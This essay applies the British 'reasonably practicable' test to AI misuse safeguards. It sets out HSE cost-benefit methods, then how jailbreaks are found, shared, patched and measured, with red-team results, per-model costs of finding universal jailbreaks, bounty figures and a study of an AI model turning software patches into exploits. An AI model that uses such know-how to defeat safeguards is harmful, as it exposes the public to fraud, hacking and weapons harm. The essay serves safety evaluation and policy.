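# How much credit to give AI safeguards that attackers learn to defeat

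## The reasonable-practicability test and the AI safeguards in question

British health and safety law requires anyone whose work creates a risk to reduce that risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", but seldom prescribes specific precautions. Engineers usually call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable", and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator, treats the two phrases as equivalent. A duty-holder (the person or firm legally responsible for the risk) must take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

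Companies that build AI models also have to decide how much protection is enough. They pay for safeguards against people who would use a model for fraud, for breaking into computers or for help with a weapon. Unlike a handrail, these safeguards lose strength, because attackers look for ways round them, tell one another what works, and start again once the developer has fixed the fault. Anyone who weighs such a safeguard against its cost has to decide how much credit to give it, meaning how much risk reduction to count in its favour, when its performance on the first day may be a poor guide to its performance a year later.

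### Edwards and the tilted scales

The legal test comes from a case about a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a mass of hard clay slid out of its unsupported side and killed him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave the owner an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), an advice charity's digest of the case, the owner could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach.

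In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith read "reasonably practicable" as narrower than "physically possible", in a passage that HSE still quotes to its inspectors. The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The defence succeeded only if the owner showed a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

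The test therefore favours taking precautions. In an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, a precaution that costs £120 and brings £100 of safety fails. Under Edwards it passes, because £120 is not grossly more than £100. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the example that spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. Most real decisions fall somewhere between these extremes.

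The burden of proof matters as much as the tilt. Parliament carried it over from the mine owner's civil defence into the criminal law. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. A prosecutor need not show that a further measure would have been good value. A firm that never found out how well a measure works, or for how long, will therefore struggle to prove that the measure was not worth having.

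HSE also bars its inspectors from considering whether a particular firm can afford a measure. It wants every duty-holder facing the same risk, large or small, to meet the same standard.

### How HSE turns the test into a sum

Risk and money have no common unit, so doing Asquith's computation literally requires putting a price on harm. HSE does this for the harder cases. Its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* divides the cost of a measure by the value of the harm it prevents. If the result is larger than the disproportion factor, the multiple by which cost must exceed benefit, the duty-holder may decline the measure.

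The checklist's worked example is a chemical plant with 25 years left to run. An explosion there would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200, and analysts put its likelihood at 1 in 100,000 a year. The benefit of preventing each type of casualty is the number of people times the value of preventing one such case, times the yearly likelihood, times 25 years. The deaths come to £6,684 and all the casualties together to £9,283. HSE thinks a disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely even for a disaster like this, so it might be reasonably practicable to spend about £93,000 to remove the risk entirely. The figure is small because the calculation counts expected harm, and the explosion will almost certainly never happen.

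The checklist still prints the 2003 values used in that example, including £1,336,800 for a death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now gives £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and £570,000 is for lost output, medical care, legal work and other financial costs. HSE publishes these newer values for its own impact assessments and for cost-benefit work on safety interventions. With the new value, the deaths alone in the chemical-plant example come to £11,320, more than the old total. Part of the rise is inflation, but a duty-holder who used the checklist's table today would undervalue a prevented death by about 40 per cent.

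HSE also splits its figure of £2,264,000 by who pays. The employer bears about £111,200, or 5 per cent. A firm that counted only its own costs would therefore ignore most of the harm it could prevent, which is a large part of the reason for having a legal test that counts all of it. An AI developer is in a similar position, because most of the people its customers harm have no connection to it.

The rules on cost, by contrast, are fairly strict. A duty-holder may count installation, training, operation, maintenance and any lasting loss of production, but only what it pays itself and only what the measure needs ("no gold plating", in HSE's phrase). It must subtract any savings the measure brings.

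Costs and benefits also fall in different years, so under HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis, analysts discount them to a common date, at 3.5 per cent a year for costs and an effective 1.5 per cent for health and safety benefits. The rate for benefits is lower because people are expected to value their safety more as they grow richer. HSE's *Annex 1*, the cost-benefit analysis for its proposals to change the accident-reporting regulations, uses the same two rates over ten years.

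Nobody has a formula for the disproportion factor. HSE reports a rule of thumb that goes back to its evidence at the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. No court has endorsed these numbers. HSE says inspectors must judge case by case, and it is wary of the arithmetic. Inputs can be wrong by a factor of three or more, and when they are, HSE does not regard a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor as compelling evidence against the measure. A cost-benefit analysis also cannot make the case on its own or excuse a firm from established good practice.

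Some engineers would drop the arithmetic altogether. Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, argues that British law does not require anyone to quantify a risk, and that later readers took Asquith's word "computation", written before commercial computers existed, far too literally. He says statistics work for road accidents because there are so many of them, but major industrial accidents are so rare that the probabilities analysts assign to them are guesses nobody can check. He wants duty-holders to make a reasoned argument about hazards and controls instead.

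He has a point about rare disasters, and the worst misuses of AI are even rarer than refinery explosions. But his objection is mainly about the likelihood of the accident. Even without numbers, anyone arguing for a precaution would have to address whether it will still work in five years.

### A machine guard over twenty years

For example, suppose an unguarded metal press in a workshop injures a worker badly enough to need a week or more off work about once every ten years. A guard would prevent 80 per cent of those injuries and last twenty years. It would cost £40,000 to buy and fit, and £3,000 a year in inspection, maintenance and slower running. The injury rate, the guard's performance and its costs are invented for illustration, but the value of an injury and the discount rates are HSE's.

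| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Injuries prevented each year (0.1 × 80%) | 0.08 |
| Value of preventing one such injury | £45,600 |
| Benefit each year | £3,648 |
| Benefit over 20 years, undiscounted | £72,960 |
| Benefit over 20 years, discounted at 1.5% | about £62,600 |
| Cost over 20 years, discounted at 3.5% | about £82,600 |
| Cost divided by benefit | 1.3 |
| Most the firm could have to spend, at a factor of 3 | about £188,000 |

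A firm that merely compared costs with benefits would leave the press unguarded, since the guard costs a third more than the injuries it prevents. Under the Edwards test, with the factor of 3 that HSE has used for workers, the firm must fit it. (A real inspector would never get as far as the sum. Guarding dangerous machinery is long-established good practice, and that settles the matter.)

The calculation behind the benefit lines is a single multiplication:

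benefit = injury rate × effectiveness × value of an injury × years

With discounting, the last term shrinks from 20 to about 17.2, because later years count for a little less. The calculation uses one effectiveness figure, 80 per cent, for all twenty years. The analyst can leave that figure outside the sum over years only because it is the same every year, and is therefore assuming constant protection, even if nobody says so. The "years" term depends on the same assumption. The steel will last twenty years, and the sum counts all twenty as years of protection.

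This shortcut is sensible for most equipment. HSE uses it because costs tend to be concentrated in the first year, while benefits, according to the HSE principles, are "more likely to be fairly constant". The chemical-plant example uses the same shortcut when it multiplies a yearly figure by 25.

Guards wear out. Hinges bend, and the interlocks that stop a press when someone opens the guard eventually stick. The £3,000 a year pays for an inspector to find worn parts and a fitter to replace them, so that the guard goes on preventing 80 per cent of injuries. The firm can budget for this because a new hinge does not make the next one bend sooner, and a manufacturer who has seen a thousand guards age can predict fairly well how the next one will. Because maintenance keeps effectiveness level at a predictable cost, the formula can treat effectiveness as a constant.

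Operators do sometimes disable machine guards, usually to finish a job faster, and HSE expects a risk assessment to allow for reasonably foreseeable behaviour. But an operator who ties back an interlock isn't trying to cause an injury, and the trick seldom spreads much beyond the workshop.

In *Interpreting ALARP*, the system safety specialists Menon, Bloomfield and Clement write the test as an inequality. A design passes unless another available design is safer and either costs less or provides enough extra safety for each extra pound spent. Each design has one risk figure and one cost figure, neither of which depends on time. They concede that this needs more work, because a system's risk can change over its life, and they observe that the definitions of ALARP in guidance from HSE and the nuclear regulator do not explicitly deal with such change.

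Their own examples are about planned changes in risk. An operator may accept more danger during an upgrade in return for less afterwards, or may decline a costly redesign for a hazard that will soon be gone. HSE also tells duty-holders to consider the whole life-cycle of a project and not to judge risk "in a slice of time". Nothing in the test therefore forbids an assessor from using a different effectiveness for each year, although the ready-made calculation has no input for yearly values.

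### The safeguards that AI developers use

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops people from using an AI model to cause harm. Developers use a handful of kinds, usually several at once.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests so that the finished model refuses, for example, to help make a nerve agent. The protection is part of the model itself and costs little to run.

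A safety classifier is an automated system that checks requests, answers or both, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It is separate from the model, so the developer can replace it without retraining the model. It uses computing power on every request it checks, and it will block some harmless ones.

Developers monitor use for patterns over time, such as one account trying fifty versions of the same forbidden question or a group of accounts acting together. Staff or automated systems review flagged activity, and developers can ban accounts as a result. A banned user has to come back under another name, which may take time and money. Some developers also check customers' identities before giving them access to a model's most dangerous abilities.

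All of these safeguards except refusal training require the developer to keep the model and run it on its own computers or a partner company's. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it can no longer ban users, put a classifier in front of the copies, or recall them.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it much more useful to an attacker, who can reuse it. A patch is a change that closes a known way of defeating a safeguard, such as retraining a classifier on examples of a new jailbreak or adjusting the model's refusal training.

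A patch restores lost protection, as the fitter's new hinge does, and the developer can count it as maintenance. But unlike with the hinge, people who used the old jailbreak notice that it has stopped working and look for another.

The terms of the press example can be applied to AI with some care. Uplift, the extra risk that the model adds to what attackers could do without it, replaces the injury rate. If a fraudster could write the same letter unaided, a safeguard that stops the model from writing it prevents very little. Effectiveness is the share of uplift that the safeguard removes. The costs include computing power, staff and, since HSE lets a duty-holder count lasting losses of production, the business a developer loses when a classifier turns away legitimate customers. By the same rules, though, the inconvenience to a chemist whose honest question the classifier blocks would not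 count unless the developer loses her as a customer. HSE wrote that rule with factories in mind, and it fits a product with very many users rather badly.

### Whether the test applies to AI developers

No British statute or regulator applies the gross-disproportion test to safeguards against the misuse of AI models. HSE comes closest with its current statement on AI, which says that the 1974 Act covers AI in the workplace like any other technology. Employers must assess uses of AI that affect health and safety at work and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, including the risk from cyber security threats. This covers, for example, a warehouse robot or an AI system that helps to control a refinery. The statement does not address what the developer of a general-purpose model owes to people whom its customers might harm, and neither did the earlier version, dated 31 December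 2025. HSE plans new guidance for 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI, but does not mention misuse.

A lawyer could try to stretch existing law to cover the misuse of AI models. The general duties protect the public as well as employees, and HSE gives the escape of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory as an example of what it regulates. An AI developer is also an employer whose work creates a risk. But HSE confines the assessment to risks that duty-holders can control, or whose consequences they can mitigate, through the way they run their undertaking. A court would have to decide how far a developer controls what a stranger does with a model's answer. The developer can monitor and ban users while it runs the model, which suggests it has some control then, but much less after it has released the weights. HSE has published nothing that extends the duty this far, and on present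 evidence its inspectors would not contact a developer who declined to renew a failing classifier.

The test is therefore borrowed here. It still fits better than most, because Parliament and the courts framed it without reference to any particular technology, and because it requires whoever creates the risk to do the justifying. But the settled practice that usually spares HSE's inspectors from making calculations does not carry over. Inspectors can point to decades of agreed standards for a factory press, though when a new technology has no relevant good practice, HSE tells them to return to first principles and compare the risk directly with the sacrifice.

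HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of the legal standard, so common practice among AI developers does not establish what the law requires. Most large AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this shows only that refusal training is affordable. Whether a company ought to do more depends on how much harm the next safeguard would prevent, which depends in turn on how quickly people get past it.

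## How AI safeguards are defeated, and how their strength is measured

People get past an AI safeguard in stages. Someone searches until they find a way around it, then keeps it private or shares it. If it spreads, people who could never have found it themselves can use it. These stages take very different amounts of effort, and most tests of a safeguard measure only the search.

### From one discovery to common use

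Few people looking for jailbreaks start from nothing. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, gathered jailbreaking techniques from published papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into 67 building blocks. Some can carry a harmful request on their own, while others only strengthen or disguise it. A jailbreak usually combines several blocks, and there are more than 100 million valid combinations. A developer cannot test them all before release, and an attacker needs only one that works.

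An attacker who finds a jailbreak also has to test it repeatedly to learn whether it is universal. With the settings Timm and colleagues chose, it takes 103 requests to be reasonably sure that a jailbreak works on at least three quarters of the requests in a field such as chemistry. The finder runs those tests once, and anyone who later receives the jailbreak can use it without repeating them.

Security researchers who find a jailbreak often report it to the developer, sometimes for a reward, and other people post theirs online. Someone who means to use a jailbreak has a reason to keep it quiet, since publishing it makes a patch more likely.

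Once a jailbreak is public, using it takes little skill. In 2023 a website called Jailbreak Chat let people post jailbreaks and vote on them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses those votes to simulate which prompts people would have picked on each day of that year. It assumes that users take any jailbreak that works and are likelier to come across popular ones. In the simulation, different prompts become popular at different times and come to dominate the daily sample. Votes show what people liked, which may differ from what they later typed into a chatbot, but the assumption that novices will use whatever works is hard to dispute. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, estimates that a person with a search engine would need about fifteen minutes to find the ingredients of some of the attacks that worked that July.

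Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that includes separate scores for discoverability and ease of weaponization. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that needs months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero for discoverability, and a public one gets full marks. A jailbreak can therefore become much more serious as soon as it is made public, even if the model hasn't changed. By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, had released the first version of a shared framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that defeat cybersecurity safeguards, according to Kumari in *Explained*.

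### Why a jailbreak is not like a bent hinge

Suppose 1,000 workshops each have a press guard with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. About ten guards will fail each year, in different places and at different times. Now suppose 1,000 would-be fraudsters all face the same AI safeguard, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone beats it and publishes the method. In most years nothing happens, but about once a century the safeguard fails for all 1,000 at once. Both cases average ten failures a year, so the formula for the metal press would give them the same value.

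A manufacturer that sees ten broken guards a year soon knows the failure rate, but an AI developer whose safeguard has gone five years without a failure knows very little about its risk. A safeguard with a 1 per cent yearly risk of failure and one with a 10 per cent risk would both probably last that long. One event can also disable many protections together, which engineers call common-cause failure. They reduce the risk by combining protections that fail for different reasons. AI developers layer refusal training, classifiers and monitoring on the same principle, but the layers help only to the extent that one trick does not beat them all.

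Attackers also choose which requests a safeguard fails on. A worn guard on a press fails whether or not anyone's hand is near, and most of the time nobody is hurt. But the people who use a jailbreak are disproportionately those the safeguard was meant to stop. A classifier that blocks 99 per cent of harmful test prompts removes 99 per cent of the risk only if attackers keep sending prompts like those in the test. Once they learn which prompts get through, they will send those.

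A jailbreak can also go unnoticed. An operator can see a bent guard, but a developer may get no signal when a model answers a jailbroken request, because the attacker has fooled the classifier that should have raised the alarm. False alarms make it harder still to tell whether safeguards have failed. Within days of Anthropic releasing its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, people publicly claimed to have jailbroken it. Kovacs, of the trade publication SecurityWeek, reported that Anthropic examined one researcher's examples and decided that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already available elsewhere. The company's wider review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous material. Anthropic may well be right, but such a review finds only the misuse that reviewers know how to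 recognise.

Release also changes who looks for ways past a model's safeguards. Before release, the developer's staff and some invited testers do this, and afterwards anyone with an account can. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government already knew of a report by Amazon researchers describing a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which explains why the company had to withdraw the model temporarily, Anthropic classes the bypass as minor because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic adds that no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was known on 30 June, and that making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

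### How long published jailbreaks kept working

The clearest measurements of how long a published jailbreak lasts date from 2023 and early 2024 and cover models that developers have since replaced several times.

*Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreaks shared in online communities on successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Prompts from the main communities did about as well on the June 2023 version as on the March one. On the November version, about 71 per cent of them succeeded less than a tenth of the time, including the ones that had worked best before. The November model would not even add one and one when the question came with one of the prompts that had stopped working. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a safeguard against known jailbreaks. Yet three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the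 time.

*JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated a set of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, nearly all the attacks weakened around 16 February 2024, while a few methods that generate prompts automatically stayed fairly steady. The results for GPT-4 changed less.

The prompts survived one update of the model more or less untouched, then failed in bulk at a later one because of something the developer did in between. Numbers like these are therefore a poor basis for estimating a half-life, the time in which a jailbreak's chance of still working falls by half. The estimate would reflect OpenAI's release schedule more than anything about jailbreaks. The studies also followed public jailbreaks, which the developer could read. A private one might have lasted much longer, but nobody could have tested it.

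A jailbreak technique can still work after a particular prompt that uses it has stopped working. By 2026, Timm and colleagues expected widely shared prompts to work poorly if copied word for word, because developers patch them. They therefore wrote and tested a new version of each prompt that used the same mechanism. How long a prompt lasts is a separate question from how long its technique lasts. The early studies answered the first question reasonably well for their time, but a technique can last through many prompts, and attackers with a little skill will write new ones.

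### Counting expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, judges a safeguard by how long a team of skilled people, called a red team, needs to defeat it. The team looks for a universal jailbreak that reliably gets forbidden answers about as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier one and more than seven hours to break the later one, roughly 40 times as long. In its announcement, the UK government called this a 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

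That description is broader than the tests. AISI describes the models only as two leading systems, so they may have come from different developers. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the categories that companies defend most heavily. Testers spent the ten minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, and the seven hours inventing a new jailbreak. Some of the 40-fold gap therefore reflects the difference between reusing a known attack and inventing one. If someone had published the new jailbreak and the developer had not responded, the next attacker might have needed only minutes.

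The figures also vary widely within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, AISI's Xander Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI found that some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. Safeguards on open-weight models failed quickly because anyone can cheaply remove the models' refusal training.

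AISI's testers can also get more done in an hour than most attackers can. OpenAI says that for one round of tests it gave the institute prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also turned off certain protections and enforcement so that testers could attack one part of the system at a time. An outside attacker gets none of this and risks losing their account. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours.

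Expert hours are nonetheless a useful measure, because safeguards that can all be defeated may still differ in how long they take to defeat. By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. All of them would have failed a pass-or-fail test, and a developer could not have learned from the result whether its extra spending had strengthened its safeguards.

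Later results are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reported that AISI's testers needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that they could not verify the final fix. Six hours is less than the earlier seven, but this test covered hacking instead of biology, so the difference does not show a decline. AISI's most recent test of this family of models, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026), did not test the safeguards, because AISI ran it with the cybersecurity safeguards turned off and measured what the models can do without them.

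### Pricing an automated attack

Expert time is scarce, and two experts may differ widely. FAR.AI's method reduces these problems by having a program assemble the attacks. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks and had one experienced red-teamer assemble another 500 by hand. They ran all 1,500 against leading models in July 2026, in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

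Timm and colleagues tested attacks in stages because running every attack on every harmful request would have cost too much. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a field and kept it if it succeeded on at least four. It then had to succeed on half of 24 new requests. They ran the remaining attacks on the field's full set of 72 requests and called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least three quarters of them. Automated graders checked whether each answer was relevant, complied with the request and contained enough of the harmful content.

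| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the attacks that one expert assembled were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one field, compared with about 6 per cent of the random ones. But the expert's gains were mostly in the places where random search also did well. On these two models, random testing was a good way to find the weak points, though it gave a poor estimate of how badly a skilled person could exploit them.

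The dollar figures need more care than the counts. The $58 is the money FAR.AI spent on random search against Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, and minor variants of the same trick should not count as separate discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost to an attacker who screens candidates cheaply, confirms the promising ones and stops at the first success, with a correction for near-duplicates. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, the average is $24, according to FAR.AI's launch statement. The estimated cost is $206 for the attacker who screens candidates first and $954 for one who skips the cheap screening, about 40 times the average. The four models rank in the same order under every method, so the leaderboard is much better for comparing safeguards than for estimating the cost of defeating them. Timm and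 colleagues make the same point, and add that the dollar figures assume an attacker who already has their tools.

The launch statement also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every field. But under the paper's definition, a universal jailbreak needs to work in only one field, and Timm and colleagues found none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The figure of more than $14,200 was calculated differently, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and so had no successes to divide by. It used the rule of three, which says that if a batch of independent tries produces no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about three per batch, with 95 per cent confidence. At that highest rate, finding a jailbreak would cost $14,200. Timm and colleagues report the same figure for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where they also found no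 universal jailbreak. The figure mostly reflects how far they searched.

By the same rule, no success in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a success rate of 3 in 1,000. Across more than 100 million possible combinations, that rate would mean some 300,000 working jailbreaks, though there may be none. The graders seldom raised a false alarm, but they missed about 24 per cent of the successful answers that human reviewers confirmed, so the true rate could be a little higher.

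FAR.AI also left out every method that adapts to the model's replies, because such attacks cost too much to run on this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. AISI's experts beat GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, but a couple of months later FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak of the model in any field. OpenAI had changed the safeguards in the meantime, so the repair may have held. A person who watches how the model responds may also find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks would miss. The published results do not show which explanation is right, and both may be true.

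### What a bounty measures

A developer can also invite outsiders to attack a safeguard and pay those who succeed. Anthropic did this with a prototype of its classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. It gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, about 16 hours each, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic let the public attack a later version in February 2025, one participant found one within a week.

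A bounty attracts people the developer would never have thought to hire, with unusual skills and their own ideas about where to look. This is closer to what happens after release than a test by a single team is. But the hours spent on a bounty are estimates, and they combine the time of experts with that of people who gave up after an afternoon.

Results from different programmes cannot be compared on one scale because they define success differently. Under Anthropic's rule, a jailbreak that got nine answers out of ten counted as a failure. FAR.AI required a jailbreak to succeed on 54 out of 72 requests, a lower proportion of a much larger set. A jailbreak that fails both tests could still satisfy an attacker who needs one particular answer.

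An unclaimed reward is weaker evidence of a safeguard's strength than its size suggests. In a later programme, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on an unreleased system, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. If nobody claims such a reward, finding a jailbreak may take more than $25,000 worth of effort, few people may have tried, or somebody may have found one and chosen not to report it. A developer needs to know how many hours people spent to tell these explanations apart, so a bounty programme that reports hours provides much stronger evidence than one that reports only payments.

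### Stronger at release, weaker afterwards

Each of these tests measures a safeguard at a single point in time. Some companies' models have stronger safeguards at release than their earlier models did, and people can easily mistake this for evidence that the safeguard on a given model holds up once the public has it.

The evidence for improvement at release is fairly good. It includes AISI's pair of models, with the reservations above. In September 2026 OpenAI also reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote and marked that test itself. FAR.AI's clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that classifiers can protect a model well even when its own refusals are only middling, although the two organisations used different attacks.

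Newer models do not always have stronger safeguards. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert found in biology fell from ten to none, but the numbers in the other four fields stayed about the same or rose. AISI found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (differences in capability accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation). It attributes the differences in resistance to how much effort companies put into defence. Timm and colleagues think the best safeguards they tested came from more than a year of repeated attack and repair.

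The evidence that safeguards weaken after release is thinner, and most of it concerns how they weaken. More people look for weaknesses, their discoveries accumulate, and copying a known attack is easy. AISI's ten-minute result is probably the best illustration because it shows how little protection remains once a weakness is public, although AISI does not say whether this weakness became known before or after the model's release. A hosted model's protection probably drops when a jailbreak spreads and recovers when the developer fixes it, while an open-weight model's protection drops without recovering.

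Release-day scores show only where that line starts. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major new model, which will show whether the starting points keep rising. To measure how fast a safeguard's strength declines, testers would have to retest the same model every month, using whatever attacks had appeared in the meantime. A cost-benefit calculation for a safeguard with a two-year life needs those monthly results.

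### What 1,000 hours without a jailbreak can prove

Suppose a developer hires a red team, which spends 1,000 hours attacking a new safeguard and finds no universal jailbreak. The rule of three applies to hours as it does to attempts. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

The upper limit on the jailbreak rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is the rate at which a test would find no jailbreaks only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the probability of finding none equal to 0.05 gives λT = 3.0, so after 1,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak, the rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 hours of public probing after release (one hour each from 10,000 people) would produce about 30 jailbreaks.

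| Hours of testing, none found | Highest rate still plausible, per 1,000 hours | Jailbreaks possible in 10,000 public hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.1 | 1 |

Anthropic's bounty belongs in the third row. To reduce the last column to one, a developer would need three times as many clean hours of testing as the public will spend, which is rarely practical for a popular product.

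Thirty is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. One way to get a central estimate is to assume that every possible rate seemed equally likely before the test. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance that the next 10,000 hours will also be clean is then 1,000 divided by 11,000, or one in eleven. Assuming that low rates were more likely gives a higher chance, about 30 per cent with a standard choice called the Jeffreys prior. Under either assumption, the public will probably find something.

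The calculation's assumptions are all somewhat wrong. It treats the rate as constant, so that testers are as likely to succeed in their last hour as in their first, and a member of the public in the sixth month does as well as one in the first week. In practice, the rate can fall as the developer patches weaknesses, and rise when somebody invents a new technique or better tools make searching easier.

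It also treats every hour as equal. If an hour of public probing is worth only a tenth of an expert's hour, 10,000 public hours amount to 1,000 expert ones, and the limit drops from 30 to 3. That correction may be right for a safeguard that only experts can beat. But the calculation also assumes that discoveries are independent, and people on forums build on each other's partial successes in a way that a small team on a deadline cannot. The public may also try things the testers' instructions never mentioned.

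Test results apply to a product only if it uses the same safeguard that was tested. Developers often adjust a classifier after testing, either to close a hole or because it was blocking too many harmless requests, and the hours testers spent without finding a jailbreak were then spent on an earlier version. The testers must also have recognised every jailbreak they produced, using a definition of a jailbreak that matches what an attacker would want.

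The count of 30 matters less than when the first jailbreak is found, since anyone can use a jailbreak once it is published. At 3 per 1,000 hours, finding the first takes an average of about 333 hours of probing. If the public spends its 10,000 hours evenly over the first week, it reaches 333 hours within six hours of release. At a rate 100 times lower, the average wait at the same pace is more than three weeks. A 1,000-hour test that finds no jailbreaks cannot rule out either rate.

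## What software patching shows about repaired defences

After someone publishes a way past a safeguard, the harm depends largely on how long the method keeps working. Software companies have had this problem for decades. They ship products with unnoticed flaws, outsiders find the flaws, and companies repair them while attackers are already exploiting them. Researchers have measured how fast attackers move and how slowly repairs arrive, and they have argued for twenty years over whether repairs make software safer.

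### From discovery to installation

Rescorla's mid-2000s paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* breaks the life of a software flaw into a series of events. A programmer makes a mistake, and the company releases it in a product. Later, somebody finds it. A well-meaning finder tells the company, which writes a patch and usually publishes it with a description of the flaw. A criminal finder keeps quiet and uses the flaw, perhaps with a few associates, until a victim notices. Either way, once the flaw is made public, attackers who had never heard of it start using it, and users start installing the patch.

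The window of exposure is the time between when attackers can first use a weakness and when its repair takes effect. A software repair takes effect on one machine at a time. A company that installs patches overnight may have a window of a day, while a hospital running the same program may have one of a year.

The number of break-ins therefore depends on how many machines remain unpatched and how many attackers are interested. Rescorla cites earlier research showing that break-ins stay fairly rare while only a description of the flaw is public, and rise dramatically once a ready-made tool is available. A published jailbreak is the same kind of ready-made tool.

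### Why a patch can set off attacks

Repairing a program changes its code, and anyone can compare the old version with the new one to see roughly where the mistake was. An attacker who might have searched millions of lines of code now has a few to study. Users who have installed the patch are safe from attacks on that mistake, but everyone else is easier to attack than before the patch was released.

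Turning a software patch into an attack used to take specialists weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix, and that attackers needed a month or more for 16 of 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis. They tested how much of that delay remains when an AI model does the work. They gave Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, 18 security patches for part of the Firefox browser. It turned eight of them into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about twelve hours. It built another eight from 21 Windows patches, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

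Firefox repairs appear in public source code before they reach users, by a median of 19 days for these patches. An attacker with such a model would study a Windows update faster than devices receive it. Microsoft's automatic service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of a company's devices, and it forces a restart on day 11.

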